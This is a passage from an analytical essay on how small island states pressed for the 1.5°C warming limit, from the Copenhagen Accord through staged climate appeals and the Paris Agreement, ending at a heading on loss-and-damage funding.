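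The word "surprisingly" compares the result with what anyone would expect of countries with almost no structural power. The result looks poor against what the islands demanded. They got no binding treaty, and they got 2°C instead of 1.5°C, with a promise to consider the lower figure later.

The strongest evidence that small island states influenced the accord is that it gave them priority for adaptation funding, alongside the least developed countries and Africa. But on the opening day the European Union had already called for about €100 billion a year by 2020, and Australia had described an emerging consensus on $10 billion a year in the short term. Donors had arrived ready to pay, so although the islands probably helped to secure their priority, it is difficult to argue that they brought about the offer of money.

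It is also uncertain who put 1.5°C into the review clause. France told the closing session that it had fought for the reference, and both Grenada and the Maldives had been in the talks. The islands had made the number famous, and without their campaign there would have been little reason to mention it. But a review required no sacrifice from the large emitters in 2009, so its inclusion does not show that moral authority led a powerful government to act against its interests.

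### The split, and the question of money

AOSIS split before the accord existed, when Papua New Guinea rejected Tuvalu's approach. The split became public on the final night, when Tuvalu and Cuba opposed the deal and Grenada, the Maldives, the Bahamas and Singapore supported it. The Solomon Times reported that some members saw the deal as the only way forward after two weeks of failure.

The disagreement was partly about tactics. The Maldives thought a weak agreement that included China and the United States was a better starting point than none. Tuvalu feared that accepting 2°C would make it permanent. At the next conference, a year later, its deputy prime minister, Enele Sopoaga, was still expressing his country's disappointment (Democracy Now!, *Life or Death*, 2010). Access to the leaders' talks probably mattered too. Grenada and the Maldives had taken part and could regard the text as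 partly theirs, while Tuvalu did not get to judge it until it was finished.

The split also let supporters of the accord claim the islands' moral authority. Nasheed urged the objectors to "leave pride aside" and adopt the accord for the sake of their grandchildren, and Rasmussen called him "the real hero of Copenhagen" (Maldives Independent's *Tepid response to Copenhagen accord, but a win for the Maldives* (2009)). Because each side included a threatened island state, critics could no longer shame a large emitter simply by pointing to the islands.

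Some objectors believed that rich countries were buying consent. Sudan called the promised $100 billion a bribe, and Cuba spoke of blackmail. Norway replied that developing countries had asked for the money. The British delegate said the choice was between an accord with funding and "wrecking the Conference". Senegal, itself a poor country, proposed that states rejecting the accord should have no access to its funds.

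These exchanges show that the money depended on the deal and that everyone present knew it, but they do not show that an offer of aid changed any particular island's position. The Maldives had other reasons to want an agreement, and Tuvalu refused despite needing the money as much as anyone. In 2010, however, the United States withheld climate funding from Bolivia and Ecuador as a penalty for declining to join the accord. Small states that depend on donors almost certainly saw this as a warning.

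### A consolation or an opening

At first the review clause looked like a consolation. It was part of a document that the conference had not adopted, and it obliged nobody to change the goal. The *Common Dreams* article recounts that 2°C gained ground at the next conferences, in Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011, while governments kept putting off the review. Even many climate campaigners began to use the higher figure, because they thought it was easier to hold leaders to a limit they had already accepted.

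Still, the clause gave the islands two things they had lacked in December 2009. The large emitters had acknowledged in writing that 2°C might not be the final goal, which made the islands' number harder to dismiss as a slogan. They had also agreed to reconsider by a fixed date what goal the science supported, the question on which the islands' expert support had been weakest.

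## Speeches and staged scenes, from an underwater cabinet to a minister standing in the sea

Small island states have often taken their case to the public as well as to negotiators, through speeches and scenes staged for cameras. They hope voters and reporters will press governments for what their delegates refused. Four of these performances, between 2009 and 2021, became famous. They are a useful test of moral authority because the speakers rely on little else, neither offering a draft treaty nor threatening to withhold consent.

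### A cabinet meeting on the seabed

On 17 October 2009, seven weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives, his vice-president and eleven ministers put on diving gear and met in a lagoon off the island of Girifushi. The ministers had taken diving lessons for the occasion. The meeting took place four metres down according to the Maldives President's Office, and six according to DW's *Underwater cabinet meeting* (2009). The cabinet communicated by hand signals for half an hour, then signed a plastic slate headed "SOS from the frontline". They planned to auction their wetsuits to pay for reef protection.

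The meeting was aimed mainly at the world's press. Reporters asked Nasheed, still in the water, what would happen if Copenhagen failed, and he replied, "We are going to die" (BBC). On the slate, the cabinet demanded that carbon dioxide be brought down to 350 parts per million, which it reckoned meant cutting global emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. AOSIS was asking only developed countries for a cut of about that size.

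According to Garcia's *Underwater Cabinet Meeting in the Republic of the Maldives*, the Maldives presented the document at Copenhagen. The accord contained neither figure. Nasheed did get into the leaders' talks there, but the dive may not be why, since Grenada's prime minister also got in without having done one.

### A poem for 126 leaders

Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, a 26-year-old poet from the Marshall Islands, spoke at the opening of the UN Secretary-General's climate summit in New York on 23 September 2014. She would be an envoy for the country in 2026. There were 126 leaders at the summit (Salon, *We deserve to do more than just survive*, 2014), but she addressed her poem to her seven-month-old daughter, Matafele Peinam. She spoke of people the sea had already driven from their homes in Fiji and Papua New Guinea, and of Typhoon Haiyan, which had struck the Philippines the year before. She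 later published the text with a recording of the performance (Jetñil-Kijiner, *United Nations Climate Summit Opening Ceremony*, 2014). Behind her, the organisers showed film of climate action around the world, some of it by young entrants in a film competition (Connect4Climate).

The audience stood to applaud, and the UN's Twitter account reported few dry eyes. The Goulburn Post, an Australian newspaper, asked at the time whether the tears would lead to action. That is hard to tell, because Jetñil-Kijiner asked for no particular target, treaty clause or payment, and leaders were at the summit to announce plans, not to negotiate, so nobody in the hall had to accept or reject anything. Governments had presumably written their announcements before she spoke. They had also just seen what Democracy Now! called the largest climate march in history, held in the same city two days earlier.

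### Mottley's sum at Glasgow

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who later spoke about AI as well, made a much more specific request at the opening ceremony of the COP26 leaders' summit in Glasgow on 1 November 2021. *Remarks by Mia Amor Mottley* (Mottley, 2021), the text filed with the UNFCCC, lists three gaps. Countries' pledges would lead to 2.7°C of warming, rich countries were $20 billion short of the $100 billion a year they had promised, and only a quarter of climate finance went to adaptation, when she thought half should.

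She then pointed out that the central banks of the wealthiest countries had created $25 trillion in thirteen years to buy bonds and support their economies. She proposed that governments issue an extra $500 billion a year in special drawing rights for twenty years and put them in a trust to finance the move away from fossil fuels. Special drawing rights are reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund creates for its members, which can exchange them for hard currency. Mottley noted that $500 billion was just 2% of the $25 trillion. The comparison makes her request look smaller than it was, because twenty years of such payments would total $10 trillion, or 40% of the $25 trillion.

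Mottley added the best-known line of the speech at the podium, and it was not in the filed text. The Barbados Government Information Service reported her saying that 2°C would be a death sentence for Barbados, Antigua and Barbuda and other countries. Democracy Now! (2021) mentioned the death sentence and the 1.5°C limit when it introduced the speech, but not the special drawing rights, which she explained herself. Global Voices' *Barbados prime minister Mia Mottley's defence of Small Island Developing States* described her as a "regional rock star". In Trinidad and Tobago, one commentator responded to the enthusiasm by telling people who liked Barbados so much to leave.

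A year later, at COP27 in Egypt, she was still asking for the $500 billion (Speakola). The Glasgow agreement came closest to her other requests by calling on developed countries to at least double their adaptation finance by 2025. Developing countries had been pressing for more adaptation money long before she spoke, so there is no good reason to credit this to the speech. Her demand was specific enough to check, unlike the poet's, but it was very expensive and depended on governments that had not come to Glasgow to negotiate the rules of the monetary system.

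### A lectern in the water

The pandemic kept most Pacific leaders away from the same conference. Only three of the fourteen leaders travelled to Glasgow, according to the Island Times. Simon Kofe, Tuvalu's foreign minister, therefore recorded a statement at Funafuti on 5 November. He stood at a lectern in the sea in a suit and tie, with his trouser legs rolled up (Reuters' *Tuvalu minister stands in sea to film COP26 speech* (2021)). He said the spot had once been dry land (SBS's *Tuvalu’s ‘underwater’ COP26 speech caught everyone by surprise, even the country’s PM*). The crew filmed about three takes before the rising tide began to unsettle the flags and the board behind him.

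Kofe had meant the video for a small event on climate mobility, the movement of people displaced by climate change. His staff posted photographs of the filming, which spread before anyone outside his team had heard the speech. One post by a Fijian journalist had more than 29,000 likes on Twitter by that Sunday. Kofe then recorded a longer version in a studio and used the sea footage for the ending. It was shown at the conference on 9 November.

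EFE's *Pacific island FM gives climate speech while knee-deep in sea* reported Kofe's main demand, that "climate mobility must come to the forefront". Much of the coverage was about the picture. Gizmodo compared it with the Maldivian cabinet meeting and with a speech the president of Seychelles gave from 122 metres below the Indian Ocean in 2019. Gizmodo also quoted Kofe's line "We are sinking, but so is everyone else", which is a different point from his demand about migration.

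Days after the screening, governments weakened the Glasgow text on coal, which Kofe told SBS he found disheartening. Prime Minister Scott Morrison did promise Australia's Pacific and South-East Asian neighbours another 500 million Australian dollars in climate finance at Glasgow, but he announced it during the leaders' summit, before Kofe filmed his speech in the sea.

The Falepili Union treaty, which Australia and Tuvalu signed in November 2023, is a better candidate for a concession to moral pressure. It lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle in Australia and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state however much land it loses to the sea. Kofe had raised both subjects in 2021, and his speech may have made them easier to discuss. But the treaty looks more like an exchange than a concession, because Tuvalu agreed in return to make no security arrangements with other countries without Australia's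 consent, at a time when Australia was worried about Chinese influence in the Pacific.

### Why a scene might persuade

A rise of 2°C is an average over the whole planet and many years, so nobody experiences it directly. Nasheed, Jetñil-Kijiner, Mottley and Kofe each tied it to a named place. Psychologists would say they reduced the "psychological distance" of climate change, the sense that it happens far away, much later and to other people. According to this theory, people think about things that feel close in concrete terms and are more willing to act on them.

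A second idea, the identifiable victim effect, is that people give more to help a particular person than to help a larger number they know only as a statistic. This is the psychology behind a poem addressed to one baby. Diplomats, too, find it harder to refuse a particular person. A delegate can object to a paragraph by putting it in square brackets without embarrassment, but it is embarrassing to turn down someone who is standing in front of the cameras, and rhetorical entrapment depends on that embarrassment.

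The diplomatic version needs a moment when the delegate has to answer. None of the four performances had one, because two were speeches at opening ceremonies, one took place in a lagoon and one was a recording. Ian Fry made his plea at Copenhagen in a session that could have acted on it, but even then the United States did not reply directly.

### The experimental evidence

Very little research tests whether appeals from threatened islands change anyone's mind. The most relevant work is *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (Schuldt, Rickard and Yang, 2018). In its two experiments, Americans completed a map task that made the Maldives seem either nearer or farther away. In the second, participants also watched and summarised a video about the dangers facing the country. Those who had seen the "near" map judged the Maldives to be closer and described the damage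 in more concrete language, but they were no more willing to support climate policies.

Researchers in Singapore repeated the design with 415 undergraduates in two samples. The map again changed how far away the Maldives seemed, but it did not make the students' language more concrete. In the first sample, liberal students who saw the near map supported climate policy more. In the second, liberals supported it more whichever map they saw. Since the near map's effect appeared only among liberals and only in one sample, it is weak evidence that making the Maldives seem closer increases support for climate policy.

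Everyone in the second American experiment watched the same video, so the experiment compared two maps and didn't test whether an island's appeal works better than no appeal. The video might have moved both groups equally. Australians and Americans in focus groups did speak of a moral obligation after watching films that linked rich countries' consumption to rising seas in Kiribati and Tuvalu. But they knew what they had just been shown and who was listening, which may have influenced what they said, and no comparison group saw a different film.

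There is also some doubt about whether a sense of distance is what stops people from acting on climate change. In opinion polls, most people already say it is happening now and close to home, and those who see it as remote are not always less willing to act.

The identifiable victim effect has fared worse. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, records that Maier and colleagues (2024) failed to reproduce a well-known 2007 study of charitable giving. They estimated the effect at 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.003, on a scale where 1 would mean that identifying the victim explained all the variation that other factors did not. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online and found no support for the idea that a single identified victim moves people most.

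Both replications concerned donations, whereas a climate negotiator has instructions from her capital and an audience at home. No experiment appears to have tested whether a speech like Mottley's or Kofe's raises support for emission cuts or compensation, let alone whether it changes what a government tells its delegates to accept. The case for these scenes therefore rests on the idea that they win attention, which can in time become political pressure.

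### How much attention the islands get

Even press attention has been scarce. From 1999 to 2018, six leading newspapers in the United States, Britain and Australia published 709 articles that connected the Pacific islands with climate change, or 0.67% of their climate coverage. Just over half mentioned the connection only once, in three sentences or fewer, and only 112 made it their main subject.

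Coverage rose noticeably from 2015, and *The Guardian* published nearly 40% of the articles between then and 2018. The most likely reasons for the rise are the Paris conference and the newspaper's decision to invest in climate reporting. Jetñil-Kijiner's poem came a year earlier, but nothing in the figures links the two. The count stops before the Glasgow conference and leaves out the Maldives and the Caribbean, so it cannot show whether the other three performances affected coverage.

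It does show that newspapers wrote more about the islands around the yearly climate conferences, and that in those weeks they wrote more about what islanders were doing and proposing and less about how vulnerable they were. This gives some support to timing a staged scene for a COP. It also suggests that the islands depend on the conferences for press attention as well as a seat in the negotiations.

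### The case against drowning islands

The geographer Carol Farbotko objected to the whole genre in *Wishful sinking* (2010). She argued that journalists and environmentalists treat places like Tuvalu as laboratories where the rest of the world can watch climate change happen. The island makes a statistical abstraction concrete, as the performances try to do, but Farbotko saw this as a new kind of colonialism. If Tuvalu matters as a warning to others, it is most useful to them when it disappears, while the people who live there want it to stay.

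Later critics have found the same habit in pictures. *Representation as Disaster* (Kempf, 2015) described a media landscape full of flooded islands and emptied states. Political scientist Olli Hellmann studied the standard photograph of a low island in a vast ocean, and argues in the University of Waikato's *Waikato researcher calls for a rethink of Pacific climate change imagery* (2025) that such pictures hide the political and economic causes of the danger and leave out Pacific people's own solutions. He accepts that they can raise awareness, but told PMN, a Pacific broadcaster in New Zealand, that they make climate change "a spectacle of loss".

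Many islanders dislike the role as well. Hilda Heine, the Marshall Islands' president, has called for more reporting on solutions (East-West Center). The Pacific Climate Warriors, a network of young activists, say they are not drowning but fighting. Pacific officials and campaigners have complained in particular about the press's interest in migration, the most common response to climate change in the 709 articles. Many of them don't regard leaving home as a solution.

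Kofe made the most famous picture of a sinking island, and his subject was migration, yet he told SBS that he wanted to change the idea of Tuvalu as a suffering and vulnerable nation. He was already studying how the country might keep its legal sovereignty if it went under water and run a government online for citizens living elsewhere. The photograph shows none of this, and he has little control over the story other people use it to tell.

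*How publics in small-island states view climate change* (Mildenberger, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 14,710 people in 55 small-island states, territories and regions in the summer of 2022. The survey found widespread concern about climate change and rising seas, which is evidence that outsiders did not invent the fear. It recruited through Facebook, so it missed people without internet access. The 2035 Initiative's *Residents of small-island states want an “all-hands-on-deck” approach* reports that respondents wanted action from every government, including their own. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of people waiting for rescue, but it is broadly consistent with what AOSIS asks for.

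### Tuvalu is getting larger

Another objection is factual. Paul Kench and colleagues (2018) compared aerial photographs and satellite images of all 101 islands of Tuvalu over about four decades. The sea there had risen roughly twice as fast as the global average, yet the country's total land area had increased by 2.9%. About three-quarters of the islands had grown and the rest had shrunk. Atoll islands are made of sand and broken coral from the surrounding reef, and waves can add this material to a shore as well as carry it away.

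Kofe's claim to be standing on former dry land is compatible with this, since one shore can retreat while the country as a whole gains land. But the finding contradicts the common picture of an island that steadily shrinks until it disappears. Kench and his colleagues concluded that most of Tuvalu's islands would remain as places to live over the next century, and that the government should plan for people to stay.

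The usual reply is that land area doesn't determine whether people can live on an island. People on an atoll depend on a thin layer of fresh groundwater, which salt can ruin even if the shoreline doesn't move. Kofe said that parts of Tuvalu were already too salty to grow crops, and Heine has described standing in a garden that had gone fallow for the same reason. A wider beach is also no higher above the waves. The past four decades are an uncertain guide to a century in which the sea will probably rise faster.

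The reply is good, but it concerns wells and soil, which are harder to photograph than a minister standing in the sea. About 7% of the 709 newspaper articles mentioned evidence that the islands were suffering less than people supposed, typically by citing atolls that had grown. This was the main message of 12% of the articles in *The Australian*. Campaigners who say that Tuvalu is vanishing before our eyes make such articles easy to write, and they risk losing the independent scientific support that the islands' case depends on.

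## Paris 2015: how 1.5°C entered the treaty

A year later at Cancún, governments formally agreed to the review that the Copenhagen Accord had promised. They adopted 2°C as their common goal and agreed to examine, between 2013 and 2015, whether it was low enough. They also agreed to consider 1.5°C. AOSIS now had a date by which the large emitters would have to discuss its 1.5°C target, but it still needed better evidence.

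### The expert dialogue

At Doha in 2012, governments set up a "structured expert dialogue" for the review, in which scientists would present findings to delegates and answer their questions. Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, credit AOSIS with getting it onto the agenda. The dialogue ran from June 2013 to February 2015, with presentations from 53 experts and roughly 260 questions from delegates. Two co-facilitators, one from an industrialised country and one from a developing country, wrote up the results in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

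At the first session, AOSIS asked for an assessment of the risks at several levels of warming, including 1.5°C. The European Union's representative said a rise of 1 to 2°C was manageable through adaptation. Chris Field of the IPCC told delegates that science alone could not settle which level was dangerous, because the answer depended partly on whose losses they wanted to avoid. His point suited the islands' case against 2°C.

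Few studies had covered 1.5°C, so the experts could tell the islands less than they needed to know. IPCC scientists improvised a comparison by counting steps on a scale of risk, where going from "very low" to "low" was one step. Going from 1.5°C to 2°C added about half a step, on average, to each major risk. At 1.5°C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, and the sea might rise by less than a metre. But in the available scenarios, warming exceeded 1.5°C before large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air brought it back down. These scenarios relied on the same technologies as those for 2°C, deployed faster and at greater cost.

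The co-facilitators concluded that it was "inadequate" to treat 2°C as a guardrail below which all warming was safe. They preferred to call it a defence line, and thought less warming would be better. They were more cautious about 1.5°C because the science behind it was "less robust", and said governments might have to keep considering it. They suggested that governments could meanwhile take the precautionary route and keep warming "well below 2 °C". The islands therefore had strong expert support for their claim that 2°C was dangerous, but weaker support for a 1.5°C limit.

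### Resistance to the findings

Some governments had tried to keep 1.5°C out of scientific documents even before the dialogue ended. In March 2014, delegates met in Yokohama to approve an IPCC summary, which included a diagram of climate risks with dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia asked for another line at 1.5°C, with support from Tuvalu, Jamaica, France, Germany and others. Opponents said this would amount to prescribing policy, which the IPCC may not do. The scientists offered to draw a line at every half degree, but the delegates could not agree on that either, and the published diagram had no lines.

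The dialogue's report met similar difficulties. Delegates had to draw formal conclusions from it for the conference, and in November Climate Action Network (2015) complained that the political conclusions were unclear even though the science was clear. The review went to Paris unfinished, on the agendas of two standing committees and of the conference itself. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, call its course there "convoluted".

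Decisions required consensus, so the islands could not force a conclusion. They could still quote the UN's report in the separate treaty negotiations, because it had already been published and nobody could withdraw it.

### The High Ambition Coalition

More than 100 countries supported a 1.5°C limit by the time the conference opened, about as many as at Copenhagen. AOSIS worked closely with the Climate Vulnerable Forum, which grew out of the summit of vulnerable countries in November 2009. The Philippines chaired the forum in 2015 and Bangladesh was a member, so some populous Asian countries backed the limit, but the large emitters still did not.

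Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, did the most to change that. His country consists of low atolls, and he told reporters that a storm had washed a boat up next to his living room, according to Climate Home News. He said the High Ambition Coalition had begun over informal drinks during a climate meeting in Paris in July 2015 (City Press, *SA powers on despite exclusion from COP21’s high ambition coalition*, 2015).

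Others date the High Ambition Coalition's origins earlier. Farhana Yamin, who advised the Marshall Islands, traces them to the failure at Copenhagen, where governments that wanted a strong deal were "stuck in silos within their own coalitions" (Yamin, in *The High Ambition Coalition*). Some of them then began meeting in the Cartagena Dialogue, an informal group of rich and poor countries. Civil Service Quarterly's *Making history* (2016) says Britain played a large part in supporting this alliance, while the European Commission's *UN climate conference* (2015) claims that the European Union had been building the coalition since 2011.

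These claims are compatible. The European Union had diplomats and aid programmes across Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and de Brum had the standing to speak for people who might lose their country. A coalition led only by a European commissioner would have looked like another attempt by rich countries to make poor ones cut emissions.

Midway through the conference, ministers and lead envoys met for dinner at a Michelin-starred restaurant and agreed to work together (King, in *Foie gras, oysters and a climate deal*). The coalition went public about two days later with the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined on Tuesday 8 December, and Canada and Brazil followed, according to The Narwhal. Members called for recognition of the 1.5°C goal and said they would block a "minimalist" agreement (Murray, in *COP21*), an unusual case of a large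 group using the threat of objection to demand a stronger agreement.

The coalition's top priority was a rule requiring countries to strengthen their targets every five years, which de Brum called "the beating heart of the Paris agreement" (Scientific American's *Glimmers of a Climate Deal Emerge in Paris*). The 1.5°C goal ranked lower. Several island nations joined the coalition, but not all. Mohamed Adow of the charity Christian Aid objected that its rich members talked about cutting emissions but said little about paying for it.

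De Brum himself said that the coalition was not a negotiating group. The South African negotiator Alf Wills said that most of its negotiating had taken place in the media, and China's Gao Feng agreed. Indian critics were harsher. Business Standard (2015) reported that the United States, while claiming to lead on ambition, was privately pressing India to drop its demand that the treaty distinguish between those who had polluted and those who suffered the consequences. Bhushan (2015), in *High ambition coalition! Are you joking?*, accused the United States of "dirty politics".

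The suspicion was reasonable, because the United States wanted a treaty with duties for China and India as well, and having poor, threatened countries ask for the same thing helped its case. Washington therefore valued the islands' approval, and this gave them bargaining power they had lacked at Copenhagen, where the large emitters reached a deal among themselves.

### The last days

On 9 December Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and president of the conference, named the temperature goal as one of three major unresolved issues. The draft still offered a limit of 1.5°C, 2°C, or 2°C with an aspiration to reach 1.5°C later (The Conversation's *How 1.5 became the most important number at the Paris climate talks*).

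Fabius had asked about a dozen ministers to look for compromises, generally in pairs from a rich and a poor country. One was James Fletcher, St Lucia's environment minister. In *Why 1.5C matters*, he and his scientific adviser, Bill Hare, recall that the French supported them strongly, while large emitters tried to reduce 1.5°C to a non-binding aspiration. Their account is first-hand, but both men had campaigned for the result and had reason to describe it as a victory over resistance.

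American officials seemed content to keep the core goal at less than 2°C but were willing to let the text mention 1.5°C. The World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015) recounts that 1.5°C had "almost been banished from serious discussion" before Paris, and that the American decision to join the coalition revived it. If that account is right, 1.5°C became a serious prospect only when one large emitter stopped resisting, although more than half the world's governments had been asking for it for six years.

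### The alleged bargain over liability

The islands also won a separate article on loss and damage, Article 8. Rich countries feared that it would lead to compensation claims, so paragraph 51 of the accompanying conference decision states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

Commentators have suggested that the islands accepted paragraph 51 in exchange for the United States and its allies accepting 1.5°C. This is plausible, since both questions remained open until late in the conference and the same governments cared about both. The United States was certainly determined to avoid new obligations. A few hours before the treaty was adopted, Secretary of State John Kerry telephoned Fabius about a single word with legal and financial implications and told him, "We cannot do this" (The Tico Times' *Anatomy of a deal*). But that word concerned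 rich countries' emission targets, and the French removed it without asking the islands for anything.

There is no direct evidence of the trade. Ourbak worked with low-lying countries on behalf of the French presidency, so he was well placed to hear of one. He and Magnan call paragraph 51 a "red line for many countries" and say that it reduced the islands' success on loss and damage, but they do not say it was traded for 1.5°C. Fletcher and Hare don't mention the paragraph. The closest contemporary report, from the World Economic Forum, describes a financial inducement instead. It says that pledges of hundreds of millions of dollars to help islands and developing countries cope with climate change accompanied the return of 1.5°C.

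A narrower exchange is easier to believe because the documents show it. The islands got their separate article, Article 8, and rich countries got a sentence limiting what it could mean. That sentence applies only to Article 8, so the islands could still look for a basis for compensation elsewhere in international law.

### What Article 2 asks of states

Article 2 sets two aims for the rise in average global temperature since pre-industrial times. The parties are to keep it "well below 2°C" and to be "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Because the first aim describes a result and the second describes conduct, the parties will plainly have missed the first if warming reaches 2°C, but will not necessarily have failed at the second if it reaches 1.6°C, since they may have tried.

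Readers can disagree about which of the sentence's two parts counts. Some officials have read it as a choice between two limits, and others as a single goal in which warming may pass 1.5°C for a time but must stay well below 2°C (AirClim's *Global climate targets*). Climate Analytics' *Latest science on the 1.5°C limit of the Paris Agreement* (2025) treats 1.5°C as the treaty's "legally significant" goal. The islands read the treaty the same way, and Hare, who heads the institute, is their ally as well as an expert. The World Court has since given its view, in an opinion that the island state of Vanuatu campaigned for.

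"Well below" has no official definition either. Lamboll and Rogelj, in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement’s limit of well below 2 °C*, explain that policy documents usually express it as a probability. Before Paris, most analysts took "below 2°C" to mean at least a 66% chance of staying under that level, so "well below" should mean a better chance. Using climate models calibrated to what scientists knew when governments adopted the treaty, they converted these probabilities into median peak warming, the level that actual peak warming has an even chance of exceeding.

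| Chance of staying below 2°C | Median peak warming |
|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83°C |
| 83% | 1.63°C |
| 90% | 1.54°C |

"Well below 2°C" means almost the same as 1.5°C on the strictest of these readings. Lamboll and Rogelj suggest that negotiators may have left this vague on purpose, or that some didn't notice it.

Lamboll and Rogelj also see a flaw in defining the limit by odds. As the century goes on, predictions of peak warming will become more precise. Suppose governments start with a 90% chance of staying below 2°C, which means aiming for about 1.5°C with a wide margin for error. Once the margin shrinks, they can aim for 1.9°C and still have a 90% chance. Lamboll and Rogelj would prevent this by fixing the median for peak warming at a value between 1.65 and 1.8°C. They add that the duty to pursue 1.5°C continues even if the world temporarily exceeds it.

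The goal belongs to the parties collectively, however one reads it. Article 2 gives no country a share of the work, and each government decides what goes in its own national plan. Article 4 adds the aim of reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions in the second half of the century, which means removing as much from the air as people put in. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *COP 21 and the Paris Agreement* welcomed the 1.5°C goal but pointed out that the treaty had no firm obligations to match it.

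### Who put the number there

Benjamin and Thomas see Article 2 as the result of a long struggle led by AOSIS, and attribute it mainly to the expert dialogue. The wording partly supports them, since "well below 2 °C" appeared in the co-facilitators' report seven months before it appeared in the treaty. But the co-facilitators had not recommended 1.5°C, so the dialogue explains the 2°C goal better than the 1.5°C one.

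Ourbak and Magnan give more weight to diplomacy. They describe skilled negotiators, well-known leaders and a sophisticated communication strategy, and credit the islands with winning over African and Asian countries. Ourbak's position gave him a close view and probably some sympathy for the people he worked with. Their article also records failures, including AOSIS's unsuccessful attempt to get special access to public grants for adaptation. They quote Ian Fry, who had pleaded for Tuvalu at Copenhagen, calling Paris "a good outcome, albeit not a great one".

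Cointe and Guillemot (2023) argue in *A history of the 1.5°C target* that 1.5°C began as a political demand within the UN talks and that scientists took it up afterwards. They call the process "political calibration", in which climate science and climate politics adjust to each other until each depends on the other. *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*, an article on their study, calls the number "a moral statement" and says no calculation produced it. That slightly overstates the case, since the islands did cite research on sea level. But no natural threshold lies at exactly 1.5°C, and the 2°C limit also began as a judgement about acceptable damage.

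Sceptics reply that the large emitters made only a symbolic concession. The plans that 186 countries had submitted by the end of the conference pointed to about 3°C of warming, and no country had to revise its plan before adopting the treaty. Jacobs (2016), in *High pressure for low emissions*, offers another explanation, that campaigning organisations forced the major polluters to give way. After the climate marches of September 2014, governments knew they had to answer to voters as well as islanders.

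The evidence best supports crediting the islands with getting 1.5°C into the treaty, but the large emitters decided how much it would bind them. No powerful government was asking for 1.5°C before AOSIS took it up, so it is hard to see how the number would have entered the treaty without the islands. The targets at Kyoto, by contrast, had several possible origins. Of the three options left in the draft, the final text is closest to the middle one, a 2°C limit with an aspiration to reach 1.5°C, and is stronger mainly because of the word "well" in "well below 2°C".

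The United States was prepared to accept a mention of 1.5°C and got one, so it is not the missing case of a powerful government giving up something it valued. India comes somewhat closer, because it had objected to including 1.5°C, which implied less room for its emissions to grow, and eventually let the treaty pass. But India kept control of its national plan, so it conceded a principle without having to burn less coal.

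### The science catches up

The decision adopted with the treaty invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how to stay within it. Governments approved the summary at Incheon, South Korea, on 6 October 2018, and the IPCC published it two days later (Citepa's *Fiche de Synthèse* (2018)). Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" this report at Katowice.

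The IPCC's 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, filled the gap that the expert dialogue had found by comparing 1.5°C and 2°C directly, and the difference was large. It also made 1.5°C look less safe than it had in 2015, when experts hoped that up to half of coral reefs might survive at that level. The report projected that reefs would decline by 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and practically disappear at 2°C.

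The islands had therefore got 1.5°C into the treaty before it had full scientific support, and the political decision led scientists to do the missing research. This supports Cointe and Guillemot's argument and complicates the idea that a weak speaker must have experts on its side before it can succeed. It was enough for AOSIS that experts agreed the existing limit was too high.

The report's most influential finding was that holding warming to 1.5°C would require bringing carbon dioxide emissions to net zero around 2050, about twenty years earlier than for 2°C. Analysts also derived shorter-term benchmarks from 1.5°C scenarios. The best known today is a 43% cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030. According to the World Resources Institute, researchers use these figures to judge national plans and companies' targets, and to set dates for phasing out coal or replacing petrol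 cars.

Britain shows how this could change policy. Its law had required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. A week after the IPCC published its report, the government asked its climate advisers whether that target was still enough, and in 2019 Parliament raised it to net zero. Other rich countries also chose 2050 for net zero. China later chose 2060 and India 2070, dates that are harder to reconcile with 1.5°C.

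A target for 2050 is easy to announce because few of the people announcing it will still be in office by then. Even Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, has claimed to be aligning its operations with 1.5°C.

### Did it lower expected warming?

Fletcher and Hare argue that the 1.5°C limit, together with the net zero goal, has shaped nearly all climate targets since Paris, including the plan to triple renewable energy and the European Union's 90% emissions cut by 2040.

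Projected warming has fallen, though by how much depends on which forecasts are compared. In the expert dialogue, scientists expected about 4°C by 2100 under business as usual and about 3°C if countries kept their post-Copenhagen pledges. A 2024 UN report estimated that existing policies would lead to as much as 3.1°C (Newswav's *What’s The Point Of A Global Climate Target?*). A year later, the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out their plans in full. The drop is therefore perhaps 1°C under existing policies and somewhat more than half a degree under promised ones, but these figures are rough because researchers changed their methods and assumptions over the decade.

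It is much less clear how much of this is due to the 1.5°C limit. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same years, largely through Chinese manufacturing and subsidies that began before Paris. The treaty's regular cycle of national plans would probably have had some effect with a 2°C limit too. What the lower limit added was earlier net zero dates and stricter benchmarks. These have mattered where a government wrote the dates into law and then acted on them, as Britain did, but nobody has shown how many tenths of a degree of warming they avoid.

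The world has made poor progress on staying within the limit itself. The World Resources Institute put long-term warming in 2025 at between 1.34 and 1.41°C. Researchers had set 42 milestones for staying within 1.5°C, and only one, the share of electric vehicles in car sales, was on track for 2030. The world could emit about 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before using up its budget for 1.5°C, and it was emitting 42 billion tonnes a year.

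## Payment for damage: the fund of 2022 and the World Court's opinion of 2025

The islands will lose some land, homes and income whatever limit is set on warming, and since 1991 they have asked the countries that caused most of the warming to pay for these losses. This claim for loss and damage has met more resistance than the temperature goal because a government that accepts it may have to send money. The islands won a fund at COP27 in 2022 and a favourable opinion from the World Court in 2025, but the fund had not paid anyone by November 2026.

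### The insurance pool of 1991

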